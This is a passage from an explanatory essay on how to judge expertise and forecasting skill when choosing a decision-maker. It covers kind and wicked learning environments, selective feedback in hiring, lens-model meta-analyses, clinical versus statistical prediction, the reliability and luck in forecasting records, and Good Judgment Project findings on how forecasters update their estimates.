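Kahneman and Klein both accepted the argument, but they had different hunches about how often professionals have confident intuitions without the skill to support them. They also differed over formulas and other formal methods. When staff resist such a method, Kahneman usually sees their resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt that the method is very useful.

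Researchers in the two traditions also hold experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues usually compare professionals with the best people in their field, whom they identify by asking peers. Kahneman's colleagues compare professionals' predictions with the best that anyone could make from the same information, often using a statistical formula. An experienced clinician who is more accurate than a novice but less accurate than the formula can do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

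How expertise is defined matters to anyone who relies on references. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn about studies that identify experts by credentials or reputation, and their own definition includes repeatable superior performance. In a field with poor feedback, colleagues may be no better than the candidate at telling who is usually right.

### Professions with and without expertise

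In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied different jobs. Those who found experts impressive had mostly looked at fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same, while those who found them disappointing had mostly looked at people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists.

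Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations and found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful group tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice, good feedback and material that doesn't change while they judge it, such as a grain sample that an inspector can look at twice.

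These lists summarize older studies that measured performance in different ways, and the four features tend to occur together, so the lists can't show which feature matters most. The second list includes personnel selectors, and a board that appoints a decision-maker does the same job.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will do well commercially may not be good at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

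A professional and the people watching her both have trouble seeing where her skill ends, and good feedback on one task can make her overconfident about another. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers, who work with standard methods and suffer directly from their errors, tend to refuse questions outside their field. A candidate's willingness to say "that isn't something I can judge" may therefore be a small point in her favour.

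### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. The education blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) discusses his example of a kind environment, the work of a meteorologist. She knows a good deal about how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and soon finds out whether it rained.

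Wicked environments can do more harm than environments with no regular cues, because people learn the wrong lesson from them. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of a hospital physician in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. More years on the ward would have given him more confirmations and made him more confident in his hunches.

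In later work, Hogarth and his colleagues Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer define the two terms by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they learnt. The environment is kind when the two match, so even excellent feedback doesn't make it kind if the feedback came from different cases. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the building's supports is unexpectedly damaged. Fighting hundreds of house fires would have taught them little about when such a building will collapse.

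### Selective feedback

Hiring is a common example of a wicked environment, because employers usually learn only how the people they hired perform. Einhorn and Hogarth described the general problem in 1978 while trying to explain why people remain confident in judgements that research had shown to be poor.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and that 70% of them would succeed if they were hired. The panel believes that it is choosing carefully, but its choices are in fact no better than drawing names from a hat. On average, the result is:

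| Group | Would succeed | Would fail | What the panel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hired | 70 | 30 | Everything |
| 900 rejected | 630 | 270 | Nothing |

The panel sees 70 successes and 30 failures among the people it hired, and concludes that it is good at choosing people. To check this, it would have to compare their success rate with the rate among those it rejected, which it never sees. Both rates are 70%, so the panel has no skill at choosing.

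A panel with worse than random judgement might not notice either. If only 60 of its 100 hires succeeded, it would still see more successes than failures, even though about 71% of the people it turned away would have done well. A skilled panel hiring for a difficult job can make the opposite mistake. If only 20% of applicants can do the work and 40% of the panel's hires succeed, the panel has doubled the success rate, but it sees 60 failures in every 100 hires and may decide that it is bad at choosing. The success rate among hires depends on the difficulty of the job as well as the panel's skill, so the panel cannot judge its skill from that rate alone.

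Experience makes the problem worse. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, people's confidence depends on how often they get positive and negative feedback and how important it seems. After ten years of hiring 100 people a year, the random panel will have seen 700 successes. Its members will probably be much more confident in their judgement than at the start, and they will have stories to support that confidence.

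Einhorn and Hogarth connect this to how hard people find it to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Here, that evidence would be applicants whom the panel rejected but who did well elsewhere, and nobody on the panel has a reason to look for them.

Decisions can also change the outcomes that people later use to check them, as the typhoid case shows. If the panel gives its favourite recruits the best training and the most patient managers, more of them will succeed, and the panel will take this as proof that it spotted their talent. A board that appoints one of two candidates has the same problem, because it never sees how the other would have done.

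### Accuracy in different fields

If feedback produces skill, people should judge more accurately in fields where they regularly learn the outcome. Researchers have compared fields using "lens model" studies. A person makes an estimate for each of a series of cases, all described by the same cues, and the researcher correlates the estimates with what happened. In one study, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived.

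Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), combined 31 studies and left out any in which judges received feedback during the experiment. The results for experts were:

| Field | Expert judges (some counted more than once) | Correlation with outcome | After correction for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | 15 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
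| Education | 40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Medicine | 258 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Business | 116 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Psychology | 59 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The order is roughly what one would expect from the feedback each group gets. Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. The education experts were teachers who predicted young children's end-of-year reading scores, and they see how all their pupils do, including those they had doubts about. The psychology experts mostly predicted whether patients or prisoners would become violent. Staff who expect violence may watch a patient more closely, and if nothing happens they can't tell whether they were wrong or prevented the violence.

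Physicians are in the middle. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn how a case ended, because the patient doesn't come back or goes to another doctor, or because the diagnosis stays uncertain. Managers also get little feedback and often can't tell whether it is accurate.

*A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) had earlier found a similar spread. The average correlation across 43 tasks was 0.42, with 0.22 in psychology and 0.58 in professional areas outside medicine, business, education and psychology.

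However, the evidence that weather forecasters perform best is weak. The 15 judges are really nine people, two of whom did four tasks each. When Kaufmann and colleagues adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished, the corrected correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.31, though they warn that this adjustment is uncertain.

Students did about as well as experts overall, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.37. But the two groups usually did different tasks, so this doesn't show that expertise is useless. One group of students forecasting sales reached a correlation of 0.98, while professional analysts predicting share returns reached 0.12. Even on similar tasks, knowing more is not always an advantage. Yates, McDaniel and Brown describe earlier signs that novices forecast share prices better than more knowledgeable people. Experts notice more cues than novices, which gives them more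 ways to go wrong if most of those cues predict nothing.

### Missing knowledge or missing cues

Lens-model researchers can also break accuracy into parts. Apart from a term that is usually small, it is the product of three numbers:

accuracy ≈ knowledge × predictability × consistency

Predictability is how well the best formula could predict the outcome from the cues, so it corresponds to Kahneman and Klein's condition of regular cues. Knowledge is how closely the judge's use of the cues matches that formula, and it depends on what she had a chance to learn. Consistency is how steadily she applies her own approach.

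The uncorrected averages give 0.92 × 0.69 × 0.95 = 0.60 for the weather forecasters and 0.17 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.12 for the psychology experts. On these figures, the psychologists' cases were at least as predictable as the weather. Their low accuracy came almost entirely from relying on the wrong cues, as one would expect of people who rarely find out whether they were right.

But the figure of 0.80 is probably too high. In three of the four studies of psychology experts, researchers had 17 to 19 cues and only 33 to 40 cases. A formula with that many cues can fit so few cases well by chance. Even a formula fitted to 40 outcomes using 19 cues of pure noise would reach a correlation of about 0.7 on average. So we can't tell from these studies whether the psychologists missed good cues or had few good cues to find.

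The clearest comparison is between tasks that the same people perform. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) found that temperature forecasts correlated with the outcome at 0.96 and precipitation forecasts at a little over 0.7. Accuracy varied much less between forecasters than between tasks. In a separate study, seven meteorologists judged the probability of hail, which is rarer, and the correlation was 0.43. An employer who wants accurate forecasts may therefore gain more from asking questions that can be answered accurately than from finding the best forecaster.

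### Clinicians and statistical formulas

In many fields, a simple formula makes better use of weak cues than an experienced professional. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this claim in 1954, after reviewing about 20 studies that mostly compared clinical psychologists' predictions with statistical ones. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues combined 67 studies from 56 years of research on the question. Formulas were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the 48 most rigorous comparisons.

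That figure probably comes from the same conversion as the 13% gain for experienced clinicians. If so, it represents an equally small effect. The size of the advantage also depended on what was being predicted, the kind of formula and how much information each side had.

A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000), which Kahneman and Klein describe, suggests that a formula is at least a safe choice. Formulas did clearly better than clinicians in 63 of 136 studies, about the same in 65, and worse in eight. Since a formula is usually cheaper than a clinician, it is often worth using even when the two do equally well.

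Consistency seems to explain much of the formula's advantage. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients from a set of 861 were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formula used the same test scores as the clinician, but it always gave the same answer to the same case.

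Most of the studies concern noisy situations with weak cues, where people struggle to detect the regularities and apply them consistently, so Kahneman and Klein don't conclude from the results that clinicians are incompetent. People usually find a strong, simple cue if they get enough practice and quick feedback. A formula needs a large set of similar past cases with known outcomes, and conditions that don't change too much. Organisations seldom have these for their largest decisions, so they usually have to choose between one person's judgement and another's.

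### Deliberate practice

K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied elite performers, thought that how people spend their years of experience matters more than the number of years. He called the useful part deliberate practice. This means exercises, usually designed by a teacher, that target a specific weakness at the edge of the learner's ability, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. For a pianist, spending an hour on eight difficult bars would count as deliberate practice, but playing for guests would not.

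In a 1993 study of violin students in Berlin, Ericsson and his colleagues estimated that the best students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with about 3,400 hours for those training to be music teachers. His view that skill depends on practice would explain why many professionals stop improving early, since they keep doing the job but stop practising once they can do it adequately.

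In a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found that deliberate practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance in games and a fifth in music and sport, but only about 5% in education and 1% or less in the professions. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.5 for games and at most 0.1 for the professions. Practice also mattered more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

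Ericsson replied that Macnamara and her colleagues had counted many activities that didn't meet his definition, such as practice without a teacher. This is a fair complaint, but such a narrow definition makes his theory less useful for choosing a decision-maker, because hardly anyone practises large decisions under a teacher with immediate feedback. The result for the professions also comes from few studies, and performance in those fields is hard to measure.

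The two positions can be reconciled. Practice needs regular cues and feedback, which games and music both supply. In professions that also have them, training can replace some years of experience. For example, researchers worked out which early signs of infection the neonatal nurses were using, then created a programme to teach those signs to new nurses.

### Checking what a person could have learnt

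Anyone considering a candidate can ask three questions about their experience with a particular kind of decision. The questions need to be this specific because someone who has learnt a great deal about one kind of decision may have learnt nothing about another. Suppose the board's candidate with 25 years of experience would have to decide on acquisitions, and has handled 12.

**How many comparable cases has she seen?** In a hypothetical example, acquisitions succeed 70% of the time if the target company's managers stay on, and 50% of the time if they leave. If she has seen only six of each kind, there is about a one-in-three chance that the deals where managers stayed did no better than the others. If she had seen 300 of each, as many cases as a physician might see of a common illness, the deals where managers stayed would almost certainly have done better.

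**How soon did she learn the outcomes?** It may take five years to see whether an acquisition worked. By then she has made two more without knowing how the first turned out, and the economy and the people involved have changed, so she can't easily tell what caused the result. If she heard from the people who ran a deal only that it "went well", the feedback was unclear as well as slow.

**Did she find out what happened to the options she rejected?** She may have turned down 50 companies for every one she bought. If she never followed them up, her successes are weak evidence of her skill, for the same reason that the 70 good recruits were weak evidence of the hiring panel's. Some people do follow up their rejections. An investor can keep a list of the companies it declined and look at them again after three years, and a university can admit a few borderline applicants at random. In *Kindness,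 Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, draws the general lesson that "we must build kind systems."

The other candidate's 300 scored forecasts do better on all three questions, at least for the kind of event she forecast. There are many of them, each is resolved by a set date, and the outcome becomes known whether she thought the event likely or unlikely.

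## Past accuracy and the problem of luck

The candidate with 300 scored forecasts has had many chances to learn, but a good score may still be partly due to luck. Before the board relies on her record, it needs to know how much of her accuracy is likely to last.

### Skill and luck in a score

Psychologists usually split a score into two parts:

observed score = true skill + error

True skill is the average score a person would get over an unlimited number of similar questions. Error is whatever moves her score on one set of questions away from that average, such as an unlikely event that happened or a run of questions about a country she knows well.

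The error can be large. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score is 0.16. But about 38% of the time at least nine of the events will happen, and she will score 0.10 or better. About 12% of the time no more than six will happen, and she will score 0.28 or worse. Someone comparing those two scores would think they came from people of very different ability. With 100 such questions, she would score between about 0.11 and 0.21 in 95% of cases.

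If error is unrelated to skill, the variance of people's scores (the standard deviation squared) is the variance of their skill plus the variance of their error. Reliability is the share that comes from skill:

reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of error)

As a record gets longer, good and bad luck cancel out and the variance of error shrinks, while the variance of skill stays the same, so skill accounts for a larger share of the variance in people's average scores. Researchers can't observe skill directly, but they can measure this share because it equals the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent sets of questions.

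### Persistence in the Good Judgment Project

In the Good Judgment Project, the same people answered many questions, and Mellers and colleagues found their forecasting skill to be "surprisingly consistent over time". This result counts against some sceptics, who thought political forecasting was almost all error. In their view, forecasters do well when events happen to match what they already believed, so accuracy on some questions should be a poor guide to accuracy on others.

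The best-known figures come from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and in the next. At that correlation, the more accurate of two forecasters in one year is also more accurate the next year about 73% of the time. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) uses the same figures to argue that superforecasters are not just lucky, since a chimp whose dart happened to hit the next Google on a list of stocks, as one in a thousand might, would be unlikely to do it again.

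However, the two figures are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean the next year, and only about 27% of them should finish in the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, which is implausibly high for records of about 100 questions.

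Teamwork probably explains part of the gap, since superforecasters worked in teams after their first good season. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work in teams or alone, and those in teams were more accurate. Kokotajlo quotes an average advantage of 23% for teams. So a superforecaster who was lucky in her first season could have kept her rank in the second with her teammates' help. The rule for keeping the title may also have been looser than the rule for winning it, and forecasters who were doing badly may have dropped out.

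The project's paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, describes superforecasters as "defying expectations of regression toward the mean" two years in a row. Luck could still have raised their first scores, because working in a team could have improved their later accuracy by as much as regression reduced it. An employer who hires a superforecaster away from her team should expect her to do somewhat worse than her record.

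### How long a record needs to be

Atanasov and colleagues avoided the problem of teams by studying forecasters who worked alone, and they counted superforecasters only in the seasons before they won the title. Their main sample had 515 people, who each answered an average of 113 questions. The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves 50 times, and the median correlation between scores on the two halves was 0.75.

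That is the reliability of a record of about 56 questions, half the average. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be, converts it to other lengths:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the known reliability, and k is the length of the new record divided by the length of the old one. For ten questions, k is 10/56, or about 0.18, and the reliability falls to about 0.35. For five questions, the reliability is about 0.21.

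The formula follows from the definition of reliability. A reliability of 0.75 at 56 questions means that the variance of skill is three times the variance of error. Error variance is 56 times as large on a single question, which makes it 56/3, or about 18.7, times the variance of skill. The reliability of n questions is therefore n / (n + 18.7).

| Questions in the record | Reliability | Chance that the better of two records belongs to the more skilled forecaster |
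|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 19 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 56 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 113 | 0.86 | 88% |
| 300 | 0.94 | 92% |

The last column assumes bell curves and averages over all possible pairs of forecasters. When two records are nearly equal, the chance is closer to 50%.

Reliability also shows how far to discount a good score. Someone who is two standard deviations better than average on ten questions should be about 0.7 standard deviations better on another ten. With the same lead on 113 questions, they should be about 1.7 standard deviations better on another 113.

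These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the questions are equivalent, so that each new one is as informative about a person's skill as the earlier ones. But some questions are so easy or so unpredictable that they hardly distinguish between forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how informative each question is. A very easy maths problem, for example, may separate two weak mathematicians but not a good one from an excellent one. Ten well-chosen questions could therefore measure skill better than ten average ones. A record on elections and treaties may also be a poor guide to someone's skill on questions about AI.

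The second assumption is that errors on different questions are independent. Suppose a record has 60 questions in 12 groups of five, and each group depends on a single event, such as a war or a banking crisis. A forecaster who is wrong about the war will be wrong about oil prices, refugees and the defence budget too. If errors within each group are perfectly correlated, the 60 questions provide as much information as 12 independent ones, and the reliability is 0.39 instead of 0.76.

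The figures also depend on how much the people being compared differ in skill. The project's volunteers varied a great deal, whereas the people on a board's shortlist may all be good. If the standard deviation of skill on the shortlist is half that of the volunteers, the variance is a quarter as large, and the reliability of a 56-question record drops from 0.75 to 0.43. A record of 300 questions would still have a reliability of 0.80, but a record of ten would have only 0.12.

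Atanasov and Himmelstein advise well-resourced tournament organisers to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. Forecasters can build a long record this quickly because they work on many questions at once.

Long records also help when an organisation combines several people's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues describe earlier work in which giving more weight to people with better past accuracy improved the combined forecast enough for it to beat prediction markets. But they mention a 2005 study by Chen and colleagues that found no benefit from this kind of weighting.

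### Decisions that are simply right or wrong

Few executives state probabilities, so a board may only be able to count how many of a person's decisions turned out right. Suppose one decision-maker is right 70% of the time and another 60%, on decisions of equal difficulty. Over a career that difference is valuable, but it takes a long time to show up clearly.

Statisticians often plan a comparison so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and only a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. The number of decisions needed from each person is then:

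n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in either direction, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.65 is the average of the two success rates. An executive who makes five large decisions a year would need 71 years to make 356 of them. Larger differences take far fewer decisions to detect. If the success rates were 80% and 60%, 82 decisions each would be enough.

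However, a board has to appoint someone, and it doesn't need this much evidence to choose. If it knows nothing else about the candidates, it should pick the one with more successes, even when the difference could easily be luck. If the board settles ties with a coin toss, this rule would select the 70% decision-maker about 70% of the time with 12 decisions each, about 75% with 20 and about 90% with 74. Short records can therefore help a board choose between two people, although they can't show that the one it chooses is better.

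Comparing people's success rates assumes that their decisions were equally difficult. This assumption matters more in high-stakes decisions than in a forecasting tournament, where everyone can answer the same questions. An executive who rescues failing companies, like a surgeon who gets the hardest cases, could have better judgement than a colleague with a higher success rate, and a longer record would not correct for the difference in difficulty.

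### Judging people by the disasters they predicted

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator sees the whole record. In public debate, people tend to look at forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 became famous afterwards. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for not warning the public. A court sentenced them to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

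Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, used a simulation to show why this is a bad way to find good forecasters. They generated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable, with one-third of the variance coming from a signal and two-thirds from pure chance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and used it correctly. The "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5, an enormous exaggeration when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The average squared errors were:

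| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error was about ten times as large. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist was more accurate. Outcomes are usually that high because chance has pushed them well above what the signal suggested, so even the best possible forecast is too low, by about 1.4 on average. The extremist's forecasts for the same cases are too high by about 1.1.

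*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters get the credit when a catastrophe they predicted happens, but nobody evaluates the forecast when it doesn't. Forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who warns of a crash every year will eventually be right and get the credit, despite the earlier false warnings.

The problem comes from selecting cases by their outcomes. Lerch and colleagues show that an evaluator can avoid it by selecting cases by the forecast instead. If someone predicted the last recession, the evaluator would check every time she predicted a recession, including the times none came. An evaluator who cares most about extreme events can also use a weighted scoring rule, which emphasizes those events without rewarding exaggeration, but this works only for forecasters who state probabilities.

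### Bold predictions that came true

A correct prediction of a surprising event can be a sign of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this result from a model and supported it with two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who takes all the evidence into account will seldom predict one. According to NYU Stern's account of the argument, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to striking information predict extreme outcomes more often and so get more of them right.

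In a simple example, two analysts forecast the same 100 quarters, in five of which the market crashes:

| Analyst | Crashes predicted | Correct predictions | False alarms | Crashes missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitable | 30 | 4 | 26 | 1 | 27 |

The excitable analyst makes twice as many correct crash predictions and nearly seven times as many errors. If a newspaper interviews an analyst knowing only that they predicted the latest crash, it is more likely to have picked the excitable one.

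The professional data came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which regularly asked economists to forecast interest rates and inflation. Denrell (2013) says in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct predictions of unusual events (six) was the least accurate overall. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

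Denrell also describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the most accurate in the last period of the data. Sohn predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. According to the newspaper, he credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Three periods are too few to judge how good a forecaster he is, but his earlier rankings suggest that a single first place is weak evidence of skill.

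Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions are no evidence of a person's competence. This seems right when an evaluator knows only about the successes. A success is then mainly evidence that the person makes bold predictions, which people most often do because they overreact. But once the evaluator also knows how many bold predictions someone has made, each one that came true should count in that person's favour. Someone who correctly predicted six rare events in ten attempts is probably very good, but someone who took 100 attempts to get six right may not be.

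Average accuracy can also be the wrong standard if some outcomes matter much more than others. An investor who backs nine failures and one enormous success may make a fortune, although most of her predictions were wrong. An interviewer made a similar point about the stock market to Denrell, who replied that people who rely heavily on whoever had the last big hit probably won't come out ahead. He was talking about following someone after a single success, but a board considering such an investor can add up the returns on all her investments to see whether the large gains covered the losses.

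### Top performers

If luck affects everyone's results by about the same amount and follows a bell curve, the person with the best results is still the best choice, even though her next results will probably be less impressive. Denrell and Liu (2012) show in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that when these conditions don't hold, the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability.

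This can happen when luck affects some people more than others. Suppose there are 900 cautious fund managers, whose annual returns average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 100 gamblers, whose returns average zero with a standard deviation of 30 points. In a typical year, about 16 managers earn more than 30%, and practically all of them are gamblers. Of the roughly 128 who earn between 15% and 20%, about 122 are cautious. An investor would therefore do better to pick from the managers who earned 15% to 20% than from those who earned more than 30%.

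Top performers can also be less impressive than they look because early success makes later success easier. A company that gets lucky one year starts the next with more money, better-known products and easier access to good staff. Its later results then partly reflect the original luck, so five good years in a row aren't five independent pieces of evidence of skill. An executive's career can work the same way if one lucky project leads to larger budgets and stronger teams.

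In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) modelled performance as skill plus noise. They found that as selection becomes tougher, the average skill of those who survive it may rise at first and later fall. This can happen if noise occasionally produces very large jumps in performance. Moderately good results then suggest skill, but a spectacular result is more likely to come from one of these jumps, which can happen to people of any skill level.

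Luck is less of a worry with Brier scores averaged over 100 questions than with profits, share prices and company growth, the results that executives usually put on their CVs. Each question can change the average Brier score only a little, and a forecaster who gambles by giving extreme probabilities receives a large penalty whenever she is wrong.

### Vague claims, easy questions and large fields

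Even a complete record can mislead if it consists largely of claims too vague to be proved wrong, such as that a country "could face serious unrest in the coming years".

Forecasters can also score well because their questions are easy. Suppose that one in ten of a group of start-ups will succeed. Someone who knows only this success rate and gives each company a 10% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.09. An analyst who scores 0.08 on the same companies does much better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%, but only about 11% better than the 0.09 she could expect from using the success rate alone.

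Another problem is that employers rarely mention how many people they considered. Suppose a recruiter tests 100 forecasters on ten questions each and picks the one with the best score. That person will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. With a reliability of 0.35, she should be only about 0.9 standard deviations better on the next ten questions. She is still the best choice available, but her first score greatly exaggerates how good she is. The more people a recruiter tests, the larger the lucky part of the winning score tends to be.

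The simplest remedy is to ask the finalists for new forecasts and ignore the scores that got them onto the shortlist. The new scores will be noisy if there are only a few questions, but they won't favour people who were lucky in the first round.

### Scoring a public figure's record

Most well-known commentators and executives have never taken part in a tournament, but an evaluator can often build a record from what they said in public. The work has four steps:

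1. **Collect every claim.** The evaluator chooses the sources and dates in advance, for instance every newspaper column and television interview from 2015 to 2024, and lists all the predictions in them. Asking the person or her admirers for examples would mostly produce hits.
2. **Fix the resolution rule.** Before looking up any outcomes, the evaluator writes down what would make each claim true and by when. Two people should do this separately and report how often they disagreed. If the commentator used a word like "likely", the evaluator can score it once as 60% and once as 90% to see whether the result depends on the reading.
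3. **Compare with a simple baseline.** Useful baselines include the usual frequency of such events, the assumption that nothing will change, and the continuation of a recent trend. If a betting market existed at the time, its odds are a harder test.
4. **Report the misses.** The results should include the failures and the number of claims that were too vague to score, because a person who rarely says anything testable has given little evidence of good judgement.

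Suppose an economist became famous for predicting a recession. An evaluator finds 60 predictions in ten years of her columns, but 24 are too vague to score. She got 21 of the other 36 right, including the recession. Assuming that next year will be like this year would have got 23 of those 36 right. A difference of two could easily be luck, so the record doesn't show that she is worse than this simple rule, but it gives no reason to think she is better either, despite her reputation.

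Tetlock's study of political experts made such a comparison on a much larger scale. In 1988, for example, he asked experts about events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence and whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup. Because he asked for probabilities in advance, the experts could not leave out their failures or reinterpret what they had said.

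He then compared them with chance and with simple statistical rules, such as extending a recent trend. According to Kokotajlo's summary, many experts did worse than chance and all did worse than the simple rules. Mellers and colleagues say more mildly that experts were frequently "hard-pressed" to beat simple models or even chance. Without these baselines, readers could not have told whether the experts made many errors because the questions were too hard for anyone.

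Tetlock chose the questions, an advantage that someone scoring old newspaper columns lacks. Commentators choose their own topics and may stay silent when they are unsure. A record built from their columns is therefore a better guide to the predictions they volunteer than to how they would answer someone else's questions. The *Wall Street Journal* survey avoids this problem for named economists because all participants forecast the same figures. A board could do the same by giving all its candidates one list of questions and waiting to see which answers prove right.

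## Changing one's mind and learning from mistakes

A board that tests candidates with forecasting questions may wait months to learn the outcomes. In the meantime, it can watch how the candidates revise their estimates and ask how they dealt with earlier mistakes. One large study measured how people revise forecasts while a question is still open. Researchers know much less about whether people who admit their mistakes judge better afterwards, and they disagree about how often people and organisations improve their methods after a failure.

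### How forecasters revise their estimates

Atanasov and colleagues also studied how their 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters revised their answers to a pool of 481 questions, half of which closed within 81 days. An estimate counted towards the forecaster's score every day until they replaced it, so anyone who missed important news for a month was likely to score worse.

The study measured three habits. The table shows how they apply to the earlier example of a forecaster who estimated the chance of Bashar al-Assad's departure at 25%, 25%, 45% and 9%.

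| Habit | Meaning | In the example | Average forecaster | Correlation with Brier score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of forecasts per question, counting the first one but not repeats | 3 | 2.0 | −0.32 |
| Magnitude | Average size of a change, in percentage points | 28 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Confirmation | Share of forecasts that repeat the previous one | 25% | 19% | 0.04 |

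More accurate forecasters, who have lower Brier scores, tended to update their forecasts more often and in smaller steps. If the measures follow bell curves, the forecaster in a pair who updates more often is also the more accurate about 60% of the time, and the one who takes smaller steps is the more accurate about 65% of the time. The updating habits and the scores came from different halves of each person's questions, so a few lucky questions can't have produced the link.

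Among forecasters who changed their forecasts equally often and by the same average amount, those who more often re-entered a forecast unchanged (confirmation) were slightly less accurate. The overall correlation between confirmation and accuracy is close to zero because people who often changed their forecasts also often confirmed them (the two habits correlated at 0.51), and the benefit of the changes offset the harm associated with confirming. On the 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better, the predicted score was 0.35 for someone who confirmed 1% of their forecasts and 0.37 for someone who confirmed 37%. The frequency and size of changes made more difference. The predicted score was 0.39 for someone who made 1.1 forecasts per question and 0.33 for someone who made 2.8. Someone whose changes averaged 10 points was also predicted to score 0.06 better than someone whose changes averaged 31 points.

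The study's 175 superforecasters had the same habits to a greater degree, making 5.1 forecasts per question and changing them by 11 points at a time. By then they had all taken a training course and were working in teams, which may explain part of the difference. Within this group, smaller changes were still clearly linked to accuracy, but the link between frequent updating and accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance. This would make sense if most of the benefit of updating comes from the first few changes, since someone who already looks at a question five times would gain less from a sixth.

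### Starting close and catching up

Atanasov and colleagues compared people's first forecasts on each question with their last, and found that changing a forecast often and changing it by small amounts point to different talents.

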